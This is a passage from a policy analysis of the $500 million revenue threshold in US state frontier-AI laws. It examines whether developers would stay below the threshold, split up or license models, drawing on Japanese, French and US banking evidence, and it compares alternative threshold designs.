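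A developer in that position might try to book $5 million or more of its December sales in January, which would delay the heavier duties by a year. But much AI revenue is hard to move this way, because a company normally records revenue from subscriptions and usage as it provides the service. If a customer starts a one-year, $12 million contract on 1 January instead of 1 December, only $1 million moves out of the earlier year. The developer could more easily shift revenue by delaying one-off licence fees or the launch of a new product.

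A developer that can shift 2 percent of its yearly revenue into the next year could get from $510 million down to $500 million at almost no cost. But a developer whose revenue triples every year has less than a 2 percent chance of being that close to the threshold. Year-end timing would therefore make avoidance cheaper for a few developers without making it common.

Costlier duties would have a larger effect. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, and Reason Foundation warns that if the required reports turn into routine filings, California's experience could push legislators "toward heavier tools". If new duties raised the cost of crossing the threshold to $40 million a year, twice the high estimate, the dominated range would extend to $580 million. A developer whose revenue triples every year would still have only about a 13 percent chance of landing in that range, but one growing 20 percent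 a year would have about an 80 percent chance.

Chilson also expects the law to change, and he advises companies that rely on the exemption to plan as though it will "narrow or vanish". California's legislature wrote in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. The more likely such a change is, the less sense it makes to give up sales to stay below $500 million, so Chilson's expectation weakens his own prediction.

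The incentive to stay below a threshold is also stronger when several states use the same one, because their separate filings, fees and audits all begin at the same revenue. If ten more states copied the $500 million threshold and each added $2 million a year in duties that a developer's existing work did not satisfy, the cost of crossing would rise from $10 million to $30 million. The dominated range would then extend to $560 million, and a developer that triples every year would have about a 10 percent chance of having revenue in that range.

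If states chose different tests, compliance costs would rise, but the added costs would not be concentrated at $500 million in revenue. Reason Foundation describes a Michigan bill that would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Capping revenue would not help a developer avoid that law. Different state rules could therefore cost developers more than a shared threshold and still cause less bunching.

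Owners who dislike the duties themselves could act as if compliance cost more than it does. If the owners of a private company would pay $40 million a year to avoid New York's ownership disclosure, they would behave as if crossing the threshold cost $50 million instead of $10 million. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly AI developers dislike these duties, and outside investors would presumably resist paying that much for privacy.

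### Support from companies far above the threshold

According to Brookings, Anthropic endorsed the final version of California's bill and said its requirements largely matched the company's existing practices. OpenAI and Google did not oppose the bill but stressed that a federal law should replace separate state rules. OpenAI later endorsed the Illinois bill, including its audit provisions. On the day the Illinois House passed that bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three states' laws, according to Mondaq.

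This support is reasonable evidence that the duties are bearable for a company that already does most of the work, but poor evidence of how a developer with revenue near $500 million would respond. A compliance cost of $10 million would be 2 percent of revenue for that developer and 0.05 percent for OpenAI, which has annualized revenue of $20 billion. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could get back below the threshold without giving up nearly all of its business, so neither was giving up a realistic way to avoid the laws when it endorsed them.

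A large developer might even benefit from the duties, because the same fixed costs would be a larger share of revenue for a competitor that takes in $600 million. That could put challengers at a disadvantage, as Chilson fears, even if none of them stops growing to avoid the threshold.

The companies' public positions are also part of a political contest. Political action committees linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars for or against "AI safety" in a New York congressional primary, according to Schneier on Security. Endorsing a moderate state law may help a company argue against a stricter one, or win favour with regulators and customers. A developer with $400 million in revenue would have similar political motives, but its support would be more informative because it would soon have to pay for compliance from much smaller revenue.

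## Whether companies would split or outsource to stay exempt

If the law looked at each company separately, a developer might stay exempt by dividing into several companies, each with no more than $500 million in revenue. Unlike capping its revenue, this could let it keep all its customers. Firms have done this where the law let them. The best evidence comes from Japan, where corporate groups set up extra companies to qualify for a tax break.

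### How Japanese groups split up

Japan introduced a 3 percent value-added tax in April 1989. A business normally owed the tax it collected on its sales minus the tax it paid on its purchases. To spare small companies the bookkeeping, the law let most businesses with sales of up to 500 million yen ($3.3 million) assume that their purchases came to 80 percent of sales.

A company that bought less than that could keep some of the tax. Suppose a manufacturer had sales of 500 million yen and spent 65 percent of that on taxable purchases. It collected 15 million yen in tax from customers and paid 9.75 million to suppliers, so it would normally have owed 5.25 million. Under the simplified method it owed 3 million and kept the other 2.25 million, about $15,000 a year. A similar company with sales of 1 billion yen kept nothing, but if it had split into two equal companies, they would have kept about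 $30,000 a year between them.

*The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (Onji 2009) describes large firms that "masquerade" as many small ones to get this benefit. The detailed figures are in Onji's 2006 preprint, which uses a survey of about 14,800 listed Japanese companies and their subsidiaries a year. Companies with sales of about 500 million yen were 12 percent more common in 1990 than in 1988, while those with sales of 570 to 990 million yen were less common. Splitting a company in the higher range in two can leave both halves under the limit. Almost all of the increase remained after Onji accounted for changes in the companies' industries, ages and other characteristics.

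The pile-up alone doesn't show that companies had split, so Onji also studied 7,619 subsidiaries founded by listed companies between 1985 and 1998. The share of new subsidiaries with sales below the limit rose from 46 percent before the tax to 53 percent in the two and a half years after it began. Japan was in a boom and groups were founding companies of every size, so Onji compared the number of small ones with the number of large ones. On this basis, the tax explains 10.7 to 12.7 percent of the companies founded from July 1988 to March 1991.

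The trucking group S-Line, for example, founded a new company in November 1988, as the tax bill was passing the lower house of parliament. The new company had the same address, telephone number and representative as an existing S-Line company. Their combined sales were 529 million yen, so a single company would have been just over the limit. Companies often split off their transport divisions, probably because a fleet of lorries can operate fairly independently of the rest of a business.

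Japan had rules against splitting, but they were easy to satisfy. In later years, even a subsidiary closely held by its parent's owners could count as separate if it was in a different industry.

New splits were most frequent 8 to 16 months after the tax began and became rarer in late 1990. The government cut the limit to 400 million yen in October 1991, 200 million in 1997 and 50 million in 2004. With the first cut, it also brought the assumed level of purchases closer to the real one in many industries. Because the decline in splits started before the first cut, Onji concludes that groups had already split off the divisions that were easiest to separate. But newspapers had reported the planned change in August 1990, just as the decline was starting, so some groups may have stopped splitting because they expected the benefit to shrink.

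A gain of $10,000 to $25,000 a year was enough to make groups split, mainly the smaller ones. But bunching was no larger in industries that had more to gain, which somewhat weakens the evidence. Splitting cost the government about 22 billion yen ($146 million) in 1990, or 0.5 percent of the tax's revenue.

For a Japanese company at the limit, a benefit of $15,000 was about 0.45 percent of sales. If crossing the $500 million threshold costs an AI developer $10 million a year, that is 2 percent of its revenue. The developer would have more to gain from splitting, relative to its size, than the Japanese companies had. Its decision would depend on whether the law treats the pieces as separate companies and on how much the separation would cost.

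### Groups near other labour-law thresholds

In France, businesses with close to 50 employees are more likely than slightly smaller ones to consist of several companies, but it isn't clear that they do this to avoid the threshold. Insee used data for 2013 and counted each group of companies as one business. Groups made up 63 percent of businesses with 40 to 44 employees and 71 percent of those with 45 to 49. The share was not significantly higher among businesses with 50 to 54 employees.

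Insee suggests that managers may be reacting to the labour rules, or may think of 50 employees as the size at which a business needs a new structure. It also found that about four in ten French groups, counting those of all sizes, consist of one company with employees and one without. This makes avoidance less likely, because adding a company that employs nobody doesn't reduce the headcount of the other.

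French courts have also limited what a business can gain by splitting. They can treat several companies as one "economic and social unit" when deciding how employees should be represented, according to Soulier Avocats' *The concept of eco-employer under french law*. This may partly explain why Mikayelyan and colleagues found no sign that firms were creating subsidiaries to stay below 50 employees.

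Labour law can influence company structure even without a size threshold. Spain made dismissals cheaper in 2012, and *Employment Protection and Organizational Structure* (Cestone, Tao and Urzúa, 2026) compares new Spanish firms with new firms in neighbouring French regions. The reform made new Spanish firms 6 percentage points less likely to belong to a corporate group. A group can move workers between its companies instead of dismissing them, which is less useful when dismissal is cheap. A large number of groups in a country with strict labour law therefore does not prove that firms are avoiding a threshold.

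Firms that can't legally avoid a threshold by splitting may still find another way. Before the US health-insurance mandate for firms with 50 or more full-time workers took effect, the co-owner of a Pittsburgh public relations firm hoped to divide it into a marketing company and a website company. CNNMoney (2012) reported that this wouldn't work, and that some owners planned to dismiss workers and cut hours instead.

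### Whose revenue counts

All three state laws count a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, the people and companies linked to it by control. In the California text published by Counsel Stack, that control can run through one or more intermediaries. If a developer with $600 million in revenue split into two companies with $300 million each under the same owner, each would still count as having $600 million.

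This test is stricter than Japan's. S-Line's group held less than half of the voting shares in its new company, which was in a different industry from the existing company. But the group's owner was the official representative of all 41 subsidiaries, so a test based on control would probably have counted the two companies together.

A company could not stay exempt by training its model through a wholly owned subsidiary. Suppose a retailer with $40 billion in revenue sets up a subsidiary to train a frontier model, and the subsidiary earns $20 million. Because the retailer controls the subsidiary, their revenues are added together, and the total of $40.02 billion makes the subsidiary a large frontier developer. The result would be the same if the retailer owned it through a chain of holding companies.

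The rule can also make a developer large because of a business unrelated to AI. If one founder controls a developer with $100 million in revenue and a hotel company with $900 million, the developer counts as large. That fits the legislature's aim of covering "well-resourced" developers only if the founder is willing to spend the hotel company's money on AI.

A minority stake is harder to classify because the result depends on whether the investor controls the developer. Suppose a technology company with $50 billion in revenue buys 30 percent of an independent developer with $200 million in revenue. If the company controls the developer, their combined revenue is $50.2 billion and the developer is large. If it doesn't, only the developer's own $200 million counts and the developer stays in the lower tier. The law never counts a share of the investor's revenue in proportion to its stake.

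California's definitions leave "control" undefined. If it means holding more than half the votes, the investor in this example doesn't have it. If it means the practical power to direct the company, a 30 percent shareholder might have it when the other shares are widely scattered, or when it can appoint most of the directors. On a still broader reading, an investor might have control because the developer depends on it for computing. The meaning of control will matter to companies such as Cohere, which is backed by Nvidia and still has revenue below $500 million, if they train models above the computing threshold.

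Other laws give more guidance. Under the US family-leave rules, several companies can count as one "integrated employer". A court opinion published by Justia lists four factors to consider: common management, connected operations, central control of labour relations and common ownership. No single factor decides the matter, so companies know what a court will examine but can't be sure of the result in advance.

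The California definitions leave other questions open too:

- **Sales between affiliates.** The law doesn't define gross revenue. Acheson and Epstein (2025), in *California SB 53*, take it to mean consolidated revenue, which would normally leave out sales within a group. Suppose a developer earns $450 million from customers and pays its own affiliate $100 million for computing. Consolidated revenue is $450 million, but adding up the two companies' separate revenues gives $550 million.
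- **Changes of ownership.** If a large company buys a small developer in June 2027, the buyer's revenue for 2026 might count at once. Or the developer might become large only in January 2028, because the two were not affiliates in 2026.

Each developer will first judge for itself whether it counts as large. As Acheson and Epstein note, only California's attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, so a competitor that suspected hidden control could do little more than complain. The law is new, so courts have had little time to settle what control means. New York's list of major shareholders would help identify affiliates, but only large developers have to file it. A developer that wrongly considers itself small would see no need to name the investor whose revenue makes it large.

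### Licensing a model instead of training one

A large company outside AI can avoid these duties without splitting by licensing a model from another company, because the California law applies only to whoever trained the model. In *More on SB 53*, Chilson argues that size thresholds can favour large buyers who hand regulated work to smaller, exempt suppliers. A bank with several billion dollars in revenue would be a large frontier developer if it trained its own frontier model, but in his reading it has no duties if it licenses and customizes one.

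Research by Perraudin and two co-authors, cited by Mikayelyan and colleagues, found that French firms used subcontractors between 1984 and 2003 to keep growing without crossing the employee thresholds.

Chilson concedes, however, that cost already pushes companies outside AI towards licensing. Suppose a bank would spend $200 million a year to build and run its own model, or $60 million to license one. It would license a model even without the heavier duties, which might add $10 million to the cost of building. The duties would change a company's decision only if building would otherwise be cheaper than licensing by less than $10 million. Few companies outside AI are likely to be in that position.

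The public loses protection only if the supplier is exempt from the heavier duties. If the bank licenses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, a large frontier developer has still assessed the model's risks and published the results. If it licenses one from a developer with $450 million in revenue, nobody has to publish a safety framework for that model. But the bank's payments count towards the supplier's revenue, so a small developer can't take on much outsourced work from large companies and stay exempt. A new $60 million contract would bring this supplier to $510 million and make it a large developer the following year.

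Customers who customize a model are less certain to stay outside the law. The California law counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts the model to a task) toward the computing used for a model. A commenter on Chilson's post asked why a company that fine-tunes someone else's model shouldn't have to count the original run. Suppose a developer used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model, and a bank used another 10^24 to adapt it. On the commenter's interpretation, the bank would be over the limit of 10^26, and its revenue would make it a large frontier developer.

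The law's wording supports Chilson. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold, and the bank itself used only 10^24 operations. Still, the law could be clearer. Acheson and Epstein advise companies to list every model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and to estimate the total computing used.

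Chilson predicts that if large companies commonly customize other developers' models, California will try to regulate those companies too. That would weaken the incentive to license a model rather than build one.

### What an AI developer would give up by splitting

The Japanese groups kept control of their new companies, so they lost very little by splitting. An AI developer would have to give up control of part of its business, because the law would otherwise add the two companies' revenues together. Even selling that part to the developer's existing investors might not be enough, because one investor could end up controlling both companies.

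An AI developer is also harder to divide than a trucking group. Its main product is often a single model, which one team trained on shared computing equipment. If two companies each trained a frontier model, they would pay for much of the same work twice. If they shared one model, one of them would depend on a licence from a company it didn't control. Both might need a copy of the weights, which would give thieves a second place to steal them from. Some of the researchers who built the model would work for a competitor, and investors who had bought a share of the whole business would have to accept the split.

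A small drop in profit could cancel the savings from splitting. For example, a developer with $600 million in revenue and $300 million in profit might save $10 million a year in compliance costs by dividing into two equal companies. The owners would be worse off if the split otherwise reduced the companies' combined profit by more than 3.3 percent. Two companies competing for the same customers could easily lose that much through lower prices alone.

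For a fast-growing developer, the saving would not last long either. If revenue tripled every year, two companies with $300 million each would have $900 million each a year later, and both would be over the $500 million threshold. At 10 percent growth, they would stay below it for about five years. A split is therefore most plausible for a slow-growing developer with a side business that its AI work doesn't depend on, such as consulting. That business would be the nearest equivalent to a Japanese group's transport division, but the developer would have to sell it rather than just register it as a separate company.

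Compute thresholds raise a similar concern, because companies might try to divide the training of a model among themselves.

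## Threshold designs that reduce bunching

A legislature can keep a size exemption and still give firms less reason to stay below the threshold. But several designs that suit French manufacturers or American banks would work badly for AI developers, mainly because AI developers can grow so fast.

### Five years above the threshold

France changed its size thresholds in 2019 with a business growth law known as PACTE. Under the text quoted in Soulier Avocats' *Loi Pacte*, a firm crosses a threshold only when it has reached it for five calendar years in a row. One full calendar year below the threshold ends the duties attached to it and resets the count. This rule does not apply to works councils. A firm with more than 50 employees for 12 months in a row must widen its council's powers within another year, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale.

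The government wanted to protect firms whose staff numbers fluctuate. Hiring ten people for one large contract no longer subjects a firm to years of duties. Some members of parliament objected that firms would plan over several years to avoid the duties. El Guerrab, Brial and Pancher proposed a three-year test instead of a five-year one in *Amendement no 520*, but did not move it. Another amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, would have restarted the count only after three years below the threshold.

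The worked example of a €5,000 duty shows why they were worried. With a yearly test, firms that would otherwise have up to 59 employees stop at 49. With a five-year test, a firm can avoid the duty by dropping to 49 in only one year out of five, which saves it €25,000. Even a firm that would like 71 employees would gain by doing so. Few firms would dismiss 22 people and rehire them a year later, but a firm with 53 could get down to 49 by leaving vacancies unfilled. The five-year test still does less harm than a yearly one if such a firm employs as many people as it wants in the other four years.

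Mikayelyan and colleagues found no effect of the law on firm sizes in the social-security records. Firms grew faster after 2020, but those with 30 to 50 employees did not speed up more than others, so a strong job market is the likelier cause. Their data end in 2022, which is too early to see whether firms dip below 50 employees in the fifth year. A firm that first reached 50 in 2020, when the rule took effect, would not have completed its five years until the end of 2024. Bunching in tax returns did shrink, but starting in 2018, before the rule applied.

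A five-year test would amount to a long exemption for a fast-growing AI developer. Suppose a developer's revenue is $600 million in its first year above $500 million and triples every year. Its revenue would be $48.6 billion in the fifth year, and the heavier duties would begin only in the sixth. The delay would matter much less for a developer growing 5 percent a year from $510 million, which would have revenue of about $620 million in the fifth year.

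It would be safer to impose the duties only after two years above the threshold, especially if a single year above some higher figure, such as $1 billion, also triggered them. A developer with one unusually good year would keep its exemption, and one that tripled its revenue would postpone the duties by at most a year.

### Averaging over four quarters

US bank regulators average a bank's assets over four quarters for many of their rules, including the stress test. Hou and Warusawitharana (2018), in *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision*, explain that the average is less sensitive to ordinary ups and downs in a bank's business. Averaging also makes it harder to avoid a threshold at the last minute. A bank with $10.4 billion in assets for three quarters would have to fall below $8.8 billion in the fourth to bring its average under $10 billion. If only the year-end figure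 counted, it could get under the threshold by selling a little over $400 million of bonds in December.

Averaging a bank's assets over time doesn't discourage it from staying small all year, and banks still bunched below the $10 billion threshold. The duties that begin at that threshold measure size at different times or over different periods, so the bunching can't show how much averaging helped.

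The state AI laws already use annual revenue, so a four-quarter average would change nothing. Averaging over two years would reduce the benefit of booking December sales in January, but it would also delay the duties for growing developers. A developer with $200 million in revenue one year and $600 million the next would average $400 million and stay exempt for another year.

### Several small steps

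Phasing in the duties replaces one large jump in cost with several smaller ones. The table compares a single €5,000 duty with five duties of €1,000 each, using the worked example's assumption that, without the duties, there would be 100 firms at each employee count.

| | €5,000 at 50 employees | €1,000 each at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that hold back | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Most employees a firm gives up | 10 | 4 |
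| Total profit given up each year | €1.9 million | €0.75 million |

Twice as many firms stay just below a threshold, but each gives up so little profit that the total loss falls by about 60 percent. More generally, splitting a duty into n equal steps multiplies the number of firms that bunch by roughly √n and divides the total lost profit by roughly √n. A regulator that judged the reform by counting bunched firms would wrongly conclude that it had made matters worse.

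The 2019 bank reform fits this pattern, since bunching faded at the old $50 billion threshold and appeared at the new ones. Siedlarek and Wang regard some bunching as a normal result of rules that tighten in steps. But the reform also lightened the rules for all but the very largest banks, so it doesn't show the effect of phasing in alone.

Having many steps also makes the law harder to follow. According to Labonte and Perkins's *Over the Line* (2021), a report for Congress, US banks take on duties at thresholds ranging from $48 million to $700 billion in assets. At the end of 2020, 160 banks were up to 5 percent below one of the thresholds they studied, and 128 were up to 5 percent above. That is weak evidence of bunching, because smaller banks outnumber larger ones anyway.

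A duty that grows smoothly from zero at the threshold has no jump, which turns the notch into a kink. Fees are easy to design this way. New York and Illinois could charge developers in proportion to their revenue above $500 million, so a developer with $510 million would pay on only $10 million. Audits are harder to scale, but a state could require one every three years from developers with less than $1 billion in revenue and every year from larger ones.

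Splitting the requirements between two thresholds would have little benefit for fast-growing developers. If half of a $10 million yearly cost moved to a second threshold at $1 billion, the chance that a developer tripling in size would land where it could profit by stopping its growth would fall from 3.6 percent to 2.7 percent. The public would also wait longer for half of the protection.

### Time to comply

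If an audit costs $3 million a year, Illinois's 90-day delay before the audit duty begins saves a developer a one-time amount of about $740,000. The developer still pays the full cost every year afterwards, so it has almost as much reason to stay below $500 million as it would without the delay.

A grace period is more useful to a developer that crosses the threshold unexpectedly, because the developer doesn't have to hire an auditor in a hurry or pay for one it may not need. Illinois developers will usually have more than 90 days' warning, since the law uses the previous year's revenue. A developer whose revenue for the year passes $500 million in September has at least six months before its audit duty begins.

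The French works-council rule gives firms a grace period of about two years. A firm with 50 employees that grows 5 percent a year would have about 55 after two years. An AI developer that triples in size every year would be nine times as large after two years, but only about 31 percent larger after 90 days. A short grace period therefore does the public little harm, even when a developer is growing very fast. California has no grace period for its framework and could add a short one.

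### Measuring research spending instead of revenue

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest deciding which developers to regulate by how much they spend on AI research. Their sample text, which uses $1 billion as an illustrative figure, covers anyone who spent more than that on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They also mention counting only spending on computing, or combining a spending test with the 10^26-operation test.

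Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly criticise the computing threshold. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They also point out that a law must specify whether to count failed training runs, or the computing used to generate training data. Developers could exploit unclear rules to keep a model just under the limit. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from a Georgetown University research centre, is more favourable to computing as a measure, which it describes as fairly easy to define and verify.

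A spending test would cover some developers that a revenue test misses. A company that spends $3 billion a year on research and sells nothing is in the lower tier of the state laws, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's text would cover it. Their text also refers to planned spending, which removes the wait until the following January as long as the company is honest about its budget.

A developer can control its research budget more precisely than its sales, so it can more easily stop just below a spending threshold. Whether this is also cheaper than limiting revenue depends on what the developer cuts. Suppose the threshold is $1 billion, a developer wants to spend $1.1 billion, and its least valuable $100 million of projects would return between $1.00 and $1.20 per dollar. Cancelling those projects would cost it about $10 million in lost profit, the same as the assumed cost of the duties. Stopping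 at the threshold would therefore be worthwhile for developers that would otherwise spend up to 10 percent above it. For revenue, the limit was 4 percent for a developer that turned customers away and about 22 percent for one that raised its prices.

These figures leave out competition. If a rival's model improves while a developer holds back its research, the developer could lose far more than $10 million, so a company trying to lead the field is unlikely to bunch under either test.

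Misreporting is a bigger worry with spending than with revenue. A company could describe researchers' pay as product development, or training costs as the cost of serving customers. It could also receive computing from an investor in exchange for shares. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a related trick, splitting research spending among several companies. They argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat linked companies as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that bad-faith evasion would be obvious. This argument is convincing for splitting, but less so for how a single company labels its spending, which outsiders rarely see.

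France's experience shows why the size that firms report needs to be checked. IPP's *Les entreprises sous-déclarent leur effectif à 49 salariés* (2022), a note from a French policy institute, concludes that declaring a false headcount seemed to have few consequences for firms. The PACTE law based most of the thresholds on a headcount that the social-security agencies calculate. A spending test for AI developers would also need records from someone other than the developer. Invoices from cloud companies and chip makers could provide them for computing, which is a reason to prefer a test of computing spending to a test of all research spending.

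A law could also use two measures and cover a developer that exceeds either. The Federal Reserve's rule on trading risk applies to banks with at least $1 billion in trading assets and liabilities, or with more than 10 percent of their total assets in trading. Hou and Warusawitharana report that none of the 30 banks covered at the end of 2017 exceeded only the percentage threshold. The percentage test had therefore added no banks, but it would stop a bank from escaping the rule by reducing only one figure. Similarly, if a law covered developers with either $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending, a developer would have to hold down both to avoid it.

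Labonte and Perkins describe the opposite design, in which a bank with more than $10 billion in assets could remain exempt if it did little trading and held plenty of capital. A safe bank would then have no reason to stay below the threshold. But every extra condition gives firms another way to rearrange themselves to qualify.

### Thresholds that rise over time

If a threshold stays fixed in dollars, inflation brings more firms under the rule each year. ICLE's example is the $10,000 limit above which US banks must report cash transactions. Congress set it in 1970, and it would now be more than $80,000 if it had kept up with prices.

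The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, now raises many of its thresholds every two years in line with consumer prices, or sooner if prices have risen by more than 8 percent (Billingsley 2025, *Final Rule regarding Adjusting and Indexing Part 363*). It never lowers them. Most of the comments it received supported the updates, though some commenters wanted a different index.

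Indexing a threshold to inflation helps reduce bunching, even though the jump in cost is no smaller, because a bank whose assets grow only as fast as prices never reaches the threshold and so never has to decide whether to stay below it. Few AI developers grow that slowly. At 3 percent inflation, a $500 million threshold would rise to about $530 million in two years, which makes almost no difference to a company that triples its revenue every year.

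Indexing the threshold to the growth of the AI market would have a large effect, but probably a harmful one. If the market doubled every year, the threshold would reach $4 billion after three years. A developer with $3 billion in revenue would then return to the lower tier, even if its models had become much more dangerous. Regulators use a similar approach for the world's largest banks, whose extra capital requirement depends partly on their size relative to other banks. That makes sense when the concern is a bank's importance to the financial system. But the state AI laws cover events such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the growth of other developers doesn't make those events less serious.

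A regulator could instead adjust the threshold by judgment. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can itself amend the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act, while California's law requires only a yearly reassessment. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that the thresholds may not keep pace with changes in AI training. Adjusting by judgment lets the law respond to new technology, but firms can't predict the result and have a reason to lobby for a favourable one.

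Legislators can also raise a threshold once. A 2024 bill in the French Senate proposed raising the threshold for several duties from 50 employees to 100. Fewer firms would be near the new threshold, since larger firms are rarer, but workers at firms with 50 to 99 employees would lose the protections those duties provide.

### Removing the exemption

If every frontier developer had the same duties, none would have a reason to hold its revenue at $500 million. The jump in compliance costs would move to 10^26 training operations, where a developer would take on all the duties at once instead of a few. Some smaller companies might then keep their training runs below that threshold.

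The main argument against removing the exemption is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller developers. For a developer with $50 million in revenue, duties costing $1 million to $20 million a year would take 2 to 40 percent of it, ten times the share for a developer with $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that exempting smaller companies protects experimentation and avoids pushing the market towards a few large firms. The exemption also lets regulators, who have few technical staff, concentrate on the most advanced developers. The French estimates support keeping it too, since Gourio and Roys found that applying the duties to every firm would reduce output by far more than abolishing them would raise it. However, there are far fewer frontier developers than small French firms, so the effect on the whole economy would be much smaller.

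Supporters of wider coverage can answer, as Chilson does, that revenue has nothing to do with risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for the largest developers may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. There is also reason from banking to be cautious about exempting firms that seem too small to matter. Labonte and Perkins note that more than 1,000 institutions, most of them small, failed during the US savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, which cost taxpayers about $124 billion by one estimate.

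Compliance cost is also a weaker objection for frontier developers than for small firms in general. CSET puts the cost of training the most computing-intensive models at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that can raise that much can probably afford $1 million a year to comply, though $20 million might stop it from training the model.

Bunching is a poor reason to remove the exemption, because few developers are likely to be near $500 million and growing slowly. The risk from smaller developers' models is a better reason, but addressing it doesn't require giving every company the full set of duties. For example, a state could require a short risk assessment from all frontier developers, and audits and quarterly summaries only from large ones.

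### What regulators could watch

Because there are so few frontier developers, regulators would have to look for avoidance company by company. California could identify many of these developers from their transparency reports, but it would not learn their revenue from those reports. Only large developers submit disclosure statements in New York and Illinois.

A short yearly filing from every frontier developer, giving its gross revenue and affiliates, would fill the gap at little cost. One year just below the threshold would mean little for a growing company, but two in a row would be more informative, because a company growing by more than about 11 percent a year can't report between $450 million and $500 million twice running. A developer that did so after years of rapid growth would deserve a closer look, though it might only have lost a customer. Monthly figures would help distinguish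 this from avoidance, particularly if sales fell in December and recovered in January.

Regulators could also ask about corporate changes made when revenue was near $500 million. Selling a consulting business to a friendly buyer, or adopting a shareholder agreement that ends an investor's formal control, could remove revenue from the total under the affiliate test. Companies can have ordinary business reasons for either change, so regulators would need to check who makes decisions afterward.

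Such figures would also help California's Department of Technology, whose first review of the definitions is due by 1 January 2027. Without them, the department will have to judge the $500 million threshold mainly from data on companies that have already crossed it.
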